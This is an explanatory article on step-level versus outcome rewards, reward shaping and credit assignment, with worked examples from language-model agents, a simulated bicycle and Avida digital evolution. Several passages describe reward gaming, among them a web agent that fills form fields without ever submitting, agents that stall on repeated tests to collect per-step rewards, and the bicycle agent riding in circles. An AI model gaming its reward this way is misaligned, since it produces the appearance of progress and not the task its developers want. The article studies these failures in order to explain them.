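# Step-by-Step Rewards and Actions Whose Value Depends on Later Steps

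## Step scores, outcome rewards and the value of a step

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to receive more of them. The designer must decide when to give the rewards. A chess program, for example, can receive a reward only at the end of the game, for winning, or after each move, according to how good the move looks. Rewards for results are hard to dispute, but they are infrequent and do not show which moves mattered. Scores for single moves are frequent, but someone has to judge each move before its consequences are known. They may mark down a sacrifice that leads to a successful attack, or reward a pawn capture that loses the game.

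Developers of language models now face this choice in practice. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on the problem and describes two waves of training, first on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, and later on tasks in which the model acts over many turns, such as browsing the web or debugging code. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, describe the alternatives as two kinds of data. Under process supervision, the record of an attempt lists every situation, every action and a reward for each action. Under outcome supervision, it lists the same situations and actions but only the total reward. Developers train a process reward model (PRM) to supply the step scores, and an outcome reward model (ORM) to predict whether a whole solution is right. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) treats the outcome reward as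 a special case of the process reward in which every intermediate reward is zero. On this view, developers have to decide which intermediate rewards, if any, should be something other than zero, and what their values should be.

### Policy, return, value and advantage

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step $t$, the agent is in some state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which may be zero. When a language model works on a problem, the state is the prefix, which consists of the problem and all the steps so far. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. In current systems, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, and training changes those probabilities.

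Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, while at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts and the learner is called myopic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless service. If it stays above a dense cluster of users, it earns a high reward now, but its battery is low and the mission may soon fail. Flying to the charging station lowers the immediate reward but can raise the return.

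Nobody knows the return of a step at the moment the agent takes it. One can only ask what return to expect, and the answer depends on how the agent will carry on. The value of a state is the expected return if policy $\pi$ continues from there. The action value, usually written $Q$, is the same expectation after a particular action:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, \pi], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, a, \pi]$$

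The difference between the two is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice at the same point:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

These quantities help address what Marvin Minsky in 1961 called the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which decisions in a long series deserve credit for its success. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The survey gives the example of a small maze in which the first action alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. Every later action on the winning side is optimal, since the agent still wins after taking it, but it contributes nothing and has zero advantage, because any other action there would have done as well.

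### One diagnostic test under several scoring rules

Suppose a programmer agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and change code, has to fix a bug. It can edit the code immediately, with a 0.4 probability that the fix works. Or it can first run a diagnostic test, which doesn't change the program but shows where the fault is, and then make an edit that works with probability 0.9. The only true reward is 1 for a working fix and 0 for a failed one, with no discounting. If the current policy chooses each first action with probability 0.5, the value of the starting state is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

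| Scoring rule | Run the test first | Edit at once |
|---|---|---|
| Visible progress (lines of code changed) | 0 | above 0 |
| Correctness given what came before | no mistake | no mistake, if the edit is plausible |
| Likelihood of success from here | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Change in that likelihood | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Outcome reward | 1 in nine attempts of ten, otherwise 0 | 1 in four attempts of ten, otherwise 0 |

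A judge of visible progress ranks the two openings in the wrong order, while a value estimate ranks them correctly before the agent has written a line. The outcome reward ranks them correctly only on average over a number of attempts, because one in ten of the attempts that begin with the test still fails.

Researchers use the term "process reward" for correctness, likelihood of success and change in that likelihood. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use it to mean correctness in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, and note that other researchers use the same term for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success. Correctness is the natural quantity for a human marker who reads a solution line by line. But once a solution contains an error, it is unclear what it would mean for the next step to be correct, so Gadetsky and colleagues train their model to locate only the first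 wrong step. Correctness also gives no basis for choosing between the two openings, because neither is an error.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) takes the other meaning and defines the quality of step $t$ as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps up to $t$. Developers can estimate this by letting the model finish the solution several times and counting the successes. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for scoring a step by how much it changes this probability. It reasons that step scores are meant to raise the rate of correct final answers, and that a model may need trivial or repetitive steps to reach one. A scorer that marks steps for mathematical merit or relevance would discourage such steps.

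At any single point, likelihood and change in likelihood rank the options identically, because the change subtracts the same starting value from each. The two scores can favor different steps when scores from different points are compared or added. Beam search compares them, since it keeps several partial solutions and extends the highest-scoring ones. *Rewarding Progress* observes that the action value combines the merit of the latest step with the merit of the position before it, so a mediocre step from a strong position can outrank a good step from a weak one. In training, the learner adds the scores up. If the programmer agent's reward at every step is the likelihood of success, it receives 0.9 for the first run of the test and 0.9 again for each repeat, so it does best by testing for as long as it can and putting off the edit. If the reward is the change in likelihood, it receives 0.25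 for the first run and nothing for the repeats.

Changes in the likelihood of success are safe to add up because the intermediate likelihoods cancel. If the agent runs the test and then fixes the bug, the likelihood moves from 0.65 to 0.9 to 1, and the scores are +0.25 and +0.10. If the edit fails, they are +0.25 and −0.90. The sum is always the outcome minus 0.65, and subtracting a constant from every attempt cannot change which policy is best. (Potential-based shaping, an older method of adding reward, relies on the same cancellation.) Jia and colleagues prove a general version: a learner that maximises summed advantages, taken from any policy, arrives at the same best policy as one that maximises the true reward. They also construct a problem in which a learner that maximises summed action values ends at least 1/3 below the best policy's total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

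Even if the scores can come from "any policy whatever", the choice of policy affects which step gets the credit. If they come from a weaker agent that can run the diagnostic test but ignores its output, so that its fixes work with probability 0.4 whether or not it tests, the test's advantage is 0. The credit moves to the edit, which scores 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 if it works and −0.4 if it fails. For a capable learner, testing first then brings 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average, while an immediate edit brings 0. The learner can still discover that testing first is better, provided it counts rewards that arrive after the test. It would learn nothing from the test's score alone. Because a step's value depends on the policy used to measure it, *Rewarding Progress* recommends measuring progress under a different policy from the one in training.

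### Per-step scores need not be local

A per-step score arrives after each step, before the attempt is over. It is also local if it is based only on the step and what came before, with no information about what tends to follow. Writers on the subject often conflate these two properties.

The PRM in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* shows that a score can be per step without being local. The model scores a solution at a marker after step $t$ without seeing later steps, as it must when a system is choosing among unfinished solutions. But the score is a forecast of the final answer, and the model learned to make that forecast from completed continuations, so knowledge of the future enters through training. A count of changed lines, by contrast, is both per step and local. The formalism of Pignatelli and colleagues also allows a single action to be scored in hindsight, using what actually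 happened in the rest of the attempt.

So a system that scores steps one at a time will give the diagnostic test a low score only if something more specific goes wrong. Three separate faults could cause this.

A PRM may misestimate the value of a step if it has little evidence about what tends to follow. Suppose a PRM is meant to estimate the likelihood of success, but its training data included few agents that read test output well. It might put the likelihood after the test at 0.5 when the true figure is 0.9. More or better evidence about continuations reduces this error, but no amount of evidence makes the score a sure guide to a single attempt, since a correct score of 0.9 will still be followed by failure one time in ten.

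The scorer may measure the wrong thing. Foresight would not improve the count of changed lines, for example, because the count is already accurate and would still measure only lines. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a web agent that was rewarded for each step separately. It learned to keep filling in form fields and never pressed submit. One fix is to reward steps only in attempts that reach the goal, but *What Broke & Why* warns against applying this rule strictly from the start. An untrained agent fails every time, so the rule would remove every step reward and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Learned scorers can also measure the wrong thing, in a less visible way. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PRM scores taken at face value can reward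 attempts that are fluent but wrong.

The learner may give no weight to later rewards, and the result can then be bad even if every reward is accurate. Suppose the outcome reward is the only reward, and it arrives one step later when the agent tests first. Testing is then worth $0.9\gamma$ and editing immediately is worth 0.4, so the agent should test only if $\gamma$ exceeds 4/9, about 0.44. A myopic learner, with $\gamma = 0$, always skips the test. The same learner would run the test if the immediate reward for each step were its likelihood of success, 0.9 for the test and 0.4 for the edit. Myopia does much less damage when the immediate score already contains a good forecast than when it leaves the future out.

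### What an outcome reward credits

An outcome reward involves no forecast, and it measures the right thing if the final check is sound. Its weakness is in how training methods assign credit to the steps. Zhang explains that common methods, including GRPO, give the same advantage, or credit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and credits each one by comparing its reward with the others'. Below are four attempts by the programmer agent, two with each opening. In this simplified version, the credit is the reward minus the group's average of 0.5.

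| Attempt | Steps | Outcome reward | Credit to each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test; delete a useful comment; edit the right line | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Run the test; edit the wrong line | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Edit at once, and happen on the right line | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Edit at once, on the wrong line | 0 | −0.5 |

In attempt 1, deleting a useful comment earns as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. In attempt 2, the test was the right move but gets the same penalty as the mistake that followed it. Over the four attempts, testing first and editing at once both average zero credit, although testing first is more than twice as likely to succeed. This result is not unusual, because with two attempts of each kind, testing first fails to average more credit than editing at once about a quarter of the time.

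More attempts help. The deletion doesn't change how often attempts succeed, so over many attempts the training signal on that choice is noise with no consistent direction. But smaller effects take many more attempts to detect. Five or six attempts of each kind are enough for the gap between 0.9 and 0.4 to reach twice its standard error. If a mildly harmful step lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, eight in ten of the attempts that contain it still succeed, and each success reinforces it. Detecting the harm by the same standard takes about a hundred attempts with the step and a hundred without, other things being equal.

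In long attempts, other things are seldom equal because many steps vary at once. In the figures Zhang collects, attempts range from about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem to more than 30,000 for a hard one. Agents that use tools take 10 to over 100 turns, and in one reported software-repair set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When every step gets the same credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang grants that uniform credit, though crude, works for shorter attempts.

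Averaging cannot remove all wrong credit. A solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer, and Gadetsky and colleagues note that outcome scores may then reinforce the faulty reasoning. If the error reliably leads to right answers on the training problems, the outcome reward does not penalize it.

Records of past attempts do not always show what a step contributed either. To measure what the diagnostic test contributed, one would restore the state just before it, have the agent edit instead, and compare the results, with the same rules governing the rest of both attempts. Zhang shows that averaging such comparisons over many restored states gives an unbiased estimate, and that without them a text log may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. In the proof, the agent's action always matches a hidden fact that the log does not contain, and the reward is always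 1. Because the log has no record of what the other action would have brought, it is consistent both with the action raising the expected reward by a half and with the action lowering it by a half. An agent that runs tests only on bugs it already half understands would produce logs that have this defect to some degree.

Researchers disagree about how far all this counts against outcome rewards themselves. Jia and colleagues argue that outcome data contain information about single steps and that the right method can extract it. Their procedure uses least squares to find step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then trains on those step rewards as if someone had supplied them. The error in judging a policy this way shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts and grows with the number of steps $H$ as $H^{3/2}$. This growth is polynomial, whereas earlier researchers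 had feared it would be exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from weak algorithms rather than poorer data. Their result holds only if the recorded attempts visit, often enough, every combination of state and action that the new policy will reach. This coverage requirement is reasonable for a robot arm, which passes through the same positions by many routes. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, and long attempts hardly ever share one. In their analysis of training on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that with token-by-token states the requirement essentially becomes one of covering whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder to meet.

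## A simulated bicycle paid for moving towards its goal

If a learner rarely succeeds by chance, an outcome reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried it on an agent that had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent learned to ride in circles.

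The agent had to keep the bicycle upright while steering it to a target 1,000 metres away. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing problem for a general audience. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the position of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. On average the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

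When the bicycle fell, the agent couldn't tell directly which of its earlier actions had caused the fall. It kept a trace for each choice of action, which rose when it made the choice and then faded. When the penalty arrived, the agent assigned most of the blame to the choices with the strongest traces. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 time steps. Traces of that length can connect a fall with the wobble before it, but a ride of a kilometre takes far more steps, and an agent that steers at random will rarely reach the goal. So Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards it.

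They didn't add a penalty for driving away from the goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a later paper of the same name, Klassen (2016) quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The bicycle earned the reward while heading towards the goal for half of each circle and lost nothing while heading away, so every lap increased its total reward.

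### The same fault on a line

The arithmetic is easier on a straight line. Suppose the agent starts three steps from the goal. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the ride, each step towards it pays 1, each step away pays 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. Going straight there returns

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 \times (1 + 10) \approx 12.8$$

while stepping forwards and back for ever returns

$$1 + 0 + 0.99^2 + 0 + 0.99^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

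The loop is worth more than going to the goal only if distant rewards count heavily enough, which here means a discount factor above about 0.96. A myopic learner would choose a reward of 1 over 0 at every step and go straight to the goal, so short-sightedness does not cause the looping.

A better judge of forward steps wouldn't have helped either, since every rewarded step did bring the agent closer to its goal. The problem is that the total reward doesn't measure net progress. An agent that takes a hundred steps forwards and a hundred back collects a hundred rewards without ending up any closer to the goal.

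### Rewarding the change in a potential

The obvious repair is to charge for steps away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the charge has to be. The designer first assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state. For the bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal, so that the potential rises as the agent gets closer. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, on top of the true reward,

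$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that this extra reward preserves the optimal policies: whatever is best with it is also best without it, and vice versa.

To see why, add up the extra rewards along any route $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, discounting each one as the learner does:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

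Each intermediate potential is added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the ride goes on forever and the potential stays bounded, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. The extra rewards then total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value from a given state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that a near-optimal policy under the shaped reward therefore falls short of the best by the same amount under the true reward.

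On the line, if $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, the three steps to the goal give extra rewards of 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. Stepping back from distance 2 to distance 3 gives an extra reward of $-0.97$.

| Route | Goal reward only | With 1 added per step towards the goal | With the change in potential added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 3.0 |

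The potential adds 3 to both routes because both start at distance 3. A fixed penalty of 1 for each step away from the goal would also stop the looping in this example, but the step rewards and penalties together would add about 3.0 to the direct route and only 0.5 to the loop. In another task, such an uneven addition could change which route is best.

The potential form is also necessary when the added reward has to be safe in a task whose workings are unknown. According to Ng and colleagues, any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless.) The lecture notes *Inverse RL* point out that Ng and colleagues' result assumes the agent's actions could have any effects. A designer who knows more about the task can safely use some other rewards. For example, if the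 reward for reaching the goal on the line were 100 instead of 10, going straight there would return about 101, and the original reward of 1 per forward step would do no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem along these lines and describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose a wall blocks the direct route to the goal. The only way round it takes five steps, and the first leads away from the goal, to distance 4. With the same potential, that first step gets a reward of −0.96, while each step spent standing still in front of the wall gets 0.03. The theorem still holds. The detour returns 12.6 in total and standing still for ever returns 3.0, each exactly 3 more than without shaping. A learner that has worked out both totals will take the detour, even though its first step has a negative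 reward.

The theorem doesn't cover how long the learner will need to work them out. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that shaping acts like a first guess. Many algorithms keep a table of estimated action values and correct it with experience. If one learner receives the shaping rewards and another receives none but has the potential added to its starting estimates, the two make the same corrections throughout. In front of the wall, the potential acts as an initial estimate that the detour leads somewhere worse. Experience will correct that estimate eventually, but the learner might have found the road sooner without it.

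Even a sensible potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that its effect depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the size of the true rewards, and derive how adding a constant to the whole potential can make it more helpful. At the wall, for example, if all estimates start at zero, the 0.03 reward for standing still makes it look better than actions the agent hasn't tried. Adding 10 to the potential of every state on the road lowers that reward by 0.1, to −0.07, so the untried actions look better and the agent has a reason to explore. The preferences among the states on the road stay the same.

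Shaping is only one way to speed up learning. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook (2004) reports that an earlier reinforcement-learning approach still couldn't ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides, and presents a two-neuron controller that can ride in any chosen direction. About twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm, other researchers used newer learning algorithms to train a single agent to ride to the target without shaping.

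The potentials of end states also need care. If a ride stops after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish, and different endings can receive different bonuses. Suppose a ditch beside the starting point ends the ride with no reward, and the designer has carelessly given it a potential of 20. Riding into the ditch would then return 22.8, against 12.8 for reaching the goal on the open line. Setting the potential to zero in every end state removes the problem. If a fall ends the ride, an agent that falls over at the starting point, at distance 3, then receives an extra reward of 3. This doesn't favour falling, because every ride from that starting point totals its true reward plus 3, and the fall only makes the extra reward arrive sooner.

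A myopic learner, however, considers only the immediate reward. It would fall for a reward of 3 rather than ride on for 1.02, and it would stand still forever in front of the wall. The proof relies on later terms cancelling earlier ones, so it does not cover a learner that ignores the later terms.

For such a learner, the ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The shaped reward for an action then equals, on average, its advantage under that policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. At the wall, the first step of the detour would score 0 and standing still about −0.1, so even a myopic learner would set off in the right direction. But errors of only 0.05 in opposite directions, in the values of two states, are enough to reverse the choice. Myopic optimisation as a safety method requires the same accuracy from whoever supplies the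 forecast.

A patient learner also gains from a potential close to the true value, because it has less left to learn. Klassen's account of the original experiments shows how one might approximate that value. The first test used a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the number of moves remaining, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. In the second test, the agent had to reach five subgoals in order, four numbered flags and then the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide in this case, because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. The potential was instead based on the assumption that the number of moves remaining was roughly proportional to the number of subgoals left.

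### Subgoals in the training of visual agents

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes between two kinds of shaping, one that rewards the level of $\Phi$ at every step and one that rewards only its improvement. Designers of agents built on language models can choose between the same two, since these agents also work through subgoals. Rewarding the level makes sense if the task is to maintain something, such as a steady speed. In a task that is supposed to end, it encourages stalling, such as the programmer agent's repeated tests.

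Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, train agents that see a series of images one at a time. When the agent moves on, the previous image disappears from its input, so it has to store what it will need. In one task it reads the text on three images and must later say which of them contained a certain word. Behind each task is a graph of subgoals, hidden from the agent, which records that storing a text depends on reading it, and so on. A checking program counts a subgoal as verified only if the agent has valid evidence for it and for everything it depends on. The potential $\Phi_t$ is the share of subgoals verified after action $t$, with some partial credit during training for searches that recover part of what the agent stored. Each action earns

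$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - \frac{e_t}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of subgoals and $e_t$ is 1 if the action was an error and 0 otherwise. An error therefore costs as much as an average subgoal earns.

The alternative is a cumulative reward, which gives the agent $\Phi_t$ itself after every action. In a task with 10 equal subgoals and 32 actions, a subgoal that the agent verifies at action 5 and keeps to the end adds 0.1 once under the net-progress reward. Under the cumulative reward, it adds 0.1 on each of 28 actions, or 2.8 in all.

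Chen and colleagues prove that the net-progress reward has three properties. The potential reaches 1 only if the agent has completed every subgoal. Losing a piece of evidence and then recovering it adds no net reward, and any errors along the way are still penalised. Partial credit for searches can never lift an unfinished attempt to the level of a finished one. Because the final answer is one of the subgoals, there is no separate outcome reward. The rewards add up to the final potential minus the penalties for errors. In the theorem of Ng and colleagues, the designer sets the leftover final potential to zero because it is unwanted, whereas Chen and colleagues make it the objective.

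They also prove a small counterpart to the necessity result. Suppose the reward for moving from potential $\varphi$ to potential $\psi$ is some function $F(\varphi, \psi)$, and the designer wants every closed loop to earn zero. Then $F$ must be a difference, $h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$. The proof uses a loop from 0 to $\varphi$, on to $\psi$ and back to 0. Define $h(x)$ as the reward for moving from 0 to $x$. Moving back from $x$ to 0 must earn $-h(x)$, because the loop from 0 to $x$ and back must also earn zero. The middle step, from $\varphi$ to $\psi$, must therefore earn $h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$.

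The cumulative reward breaks this rule, and Chen and colleagues construct a case in which a failure scores higher than a success. With 10 subgoals and 32 actions, an agent that verifies nine subgoals in its first action and never answers collects 28.8, while one that advances steadily and answers at the last action collects 16.5. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because no real agent gathers all its evidence in one action, and the failing agent's lead comes largely from that head start. A more realistic danger is that an agent delays its answer. If answering ends the attempt, an agent that holds the other nine subgoals gains another 0.9 for each action it takes before answering.

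Chen and colleagues trained versions of a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that differed only in the reward. On 500 test tasks, the model trained on net progress completed every subgoal in 25.8% of cases, against 22.6% with the cumulative reward and 23.8% with no progress reward. On 200 separate tasks, the figures were 15.5%, 12.0% and 12.5%. The cumulative reward did slightly worse than no progress reward on both sets, although the gap on the larger set is only six tasks. The advantage of net progress over the cumulative reward is better supported, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points on the 500 tasks. That interval reflects the choice of test tasks, not how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. On the larger set, however, the average share of subgoals verified was highest for the model trained without a progress reward, at 54.1%, against 51.8%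 for net progress.

According to Chen and colleagues, the cumulative reward is weak because it rewards the agent again for subgoals it has already reached. Their training method suggests a more specific cause. It weights each action by only its immediate reward, so the model can't be learning to loop in order to collect later rewards. But the cumulative reward is positive for any harmless action taken while the agent holds some evidence, so the method reinforces that action even if it achieves nothing. Under the net-progress reward, an action that changes nothing gets zero reward and has no effect on the update.

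A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, completed 60.0% of 200 tasks with the full method and 48.5% with standard GRPO, which rewards only the final answer and spreads the credit over the whole attempt. The progress reward accounts for only part of this gain. When Chen and colleagues kept the reward for the final answer but gave all the credit to the action that submitted it, the model reached 53.5%. When they kept the progress reward but gave every action in an attempt the same credit, it reached 54.0%. Each change alone added about ten completed tasks, and the two together added 23.

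The method uses only immediate rewards, so the cancellation of later terms does not protect it, and its results depend heavily on how finely the graph divides the task. Reading a text and storing it both earn credit because the designers made each a subgoal. An action that only prepares for a subgoal, without verifying anything itself, earns zero, and the method learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues could write detailed graphs because they built the tasks from annotated images, so the checking program already had the right answer to every intermediate question.

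## Digital evolution, where some necessary steps are harmful when they occur

Unlike the bicycle and image tasks, whose designers knew roughly which steps led towards the goal, biological evolution has no designer. A lineage sometimes reaches a useful trait only through a change that was harmful when it occurred. Biologists can rarely watch this happen, because the intermediate forms die out. Digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete with one another, leave a complete record, so researchers can undo a single mutation and run the program again.

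### Fitness, reproductive value and sign epistasis

An organism's fitness is its expected reproductive success, usually measured relative to the rest of its population. In a stable population where parents average one offspring each, a type that averages 1.1 becomes more common. A mutation is harmful, or deleterious, if it lowers fitness, and neutral if it leaves fitness unchanged. Natural selection is myopic, in the reinforcement learning sense, because it acts only on present fitness. If a mutation's benefit depends on a second mutation that hasn't happened yet, selection does not favor the first mutation for that benefit.

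Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, introduced a measure with a longer horizon called reproductive value, which is an individual's expected contribution to later generations. A young adult has a higher reproductive value than a newborn with the same genes, because the newborn may die before it can breed. Reproductive value is the counterpart of the value of a state, and it can include the chance that a descendant will acquire the missing second mutation.

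The effect of a mutation often depends on which other mutations the organism carries, which geneticists call epistasis. In sign epistasis, a mutation that is harmful alone becomes helpful in combination with another. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010), a dissertation on digital organisms, describes two forms, in which either one or both of the mutations are harmful alone but the pair together is an improvement. A fitness valley separates the old type from the better one. It corresponds to the wall that stopped the myopic learner, but evolving populations sometimes cross it.

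### Rewards for simple functions in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in Avida, a software platform where each organism is a program with its own simulated processor. An organism's genome is a circular list of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The organism copies its genome one instruction at a time and then divides. Each copied instruction has a 0.0025 probability of changing into a different one, and each copied genome has a 0.05 probability of gaining an instruction and the same probability of losing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Every run began with 3,600 identical ancestors on a grid of 3,600 cells. Each newborn went into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it and replaced the occupant. At the ancestor's speed of reproduction, a run lasted about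 15,900 generations.

Running one instruction uses one unit of energy, so an organism with more energy reproduces faster. Organisms can increase their energy supply by performing logic functions. An organism reads in strings of 32 bits, combines them and outputs the result. If all 32 output bits are correct for one of nine functions, the organism's energy supply is multiplied by the reward for that function. The only logic instruction is `nand`, which gives 0 if both input bits are 1 and 1 otherwise, so organisms have to build every other function out of it. A function that needs at least $n$ `nand` operations has a reward of $2^n$.

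| Function | Output is 1 where | `nand` operations needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | A or B is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

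An organism earns each reward only once in its life, so it can't profit from repetition as the bicycle agent did. A lineage that loses a function also loses the reward for it, so repeatedly gaining and losing a function brings no lasting benefit.

The experiment focused on EQU ("equals"), the hardest of the nine functions. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for it took 19 instructions. The ancestor performed none of the nine, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest one. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same.

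| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 reward schemes, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations in each. At least one population evolved EQU under every scheme, so no single simpler function or pair of them was indispensable. The drop from 46% to 34% may be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.08).

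When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, even though these populations tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million when all nine rewards were available. They tried more because their genomes stayed shorter and they reproduced faster. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

Besides indicating a direction, the rewards for simple functions preserved working parts. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and it also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. Selection for the simpler functions had kept these 22 instructions in place until further mutations gave them a role in EQU too.

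Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a complex function whose simpler components were also useful. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this situation. The objection is stronger when applied to reward design, because the experimenters already knew how to build EQU from `nand` operations and could grade every function by difficulty. Their result shows that rewarding real components can make a complex function reachable, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the components of a task that nobody has yet broken down.

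### A harmful mutation one step before EQU

In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the line of descent from the ancestor to the first organism with EQU had 111 steps, each a generation in which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One disrupted copying, and the next mutation cancelled the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and at step 111 a mutation in one of their offspring produced EQU.

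Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU needed the harmful mutation from step 110 or whether that mutation had just happened to occur before a valuable one. They reversed it in the first organism with EQU, and EQU disappeared, so the new function depended on the earlier damage. Losing NAND had halved the organism's energy supply. The next mutation also destroyed AND, which divided the supply by 4, but it produced EQU, which multiplied it by 32. Leaving aside any change in copying speed, fitness fell from 1 to 0.5 and then rose to 4.

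They applied the same test to the other populations that evolved EQU. In five of the 23, including this one, the mutation immediately before EQU had been harmful when it occurred. Reversing it destroyed EQU in three of the five. The test covers only the last step before EQU, so earlier harmful mutations may also have contributed. It also shows only that a particular genome depended on a particular mutation. Most of the populations reached EQU by other routes, without a harmful step just before it.

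In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU destroyed at least one function that the parent had performed. Without a reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 completing mutations would have been harmful overall, so a scorer that rewarded only the eight simpler functions would have marked those 20 as mistakes.

### How a population crosses a valley

When a mutation halves fitness, each organism that carries it leaves half an offspring on average. The mutant and its descendants form a family with an expected total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ⋯ = 2 members before dying out. The genome that had lost NAND had just two carriers. In general, if the mutation lowers fitness by a fraction $\delta$, the expected size of the family is $1/\delta$. The population crosses the valley if a member of such a family acquires the second mutation before the family dies out. Covert explains that the harmful type may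 appear and vanish several times before this happens and never has to spread through the population. Geneticists call this process stochastic tunnelling.

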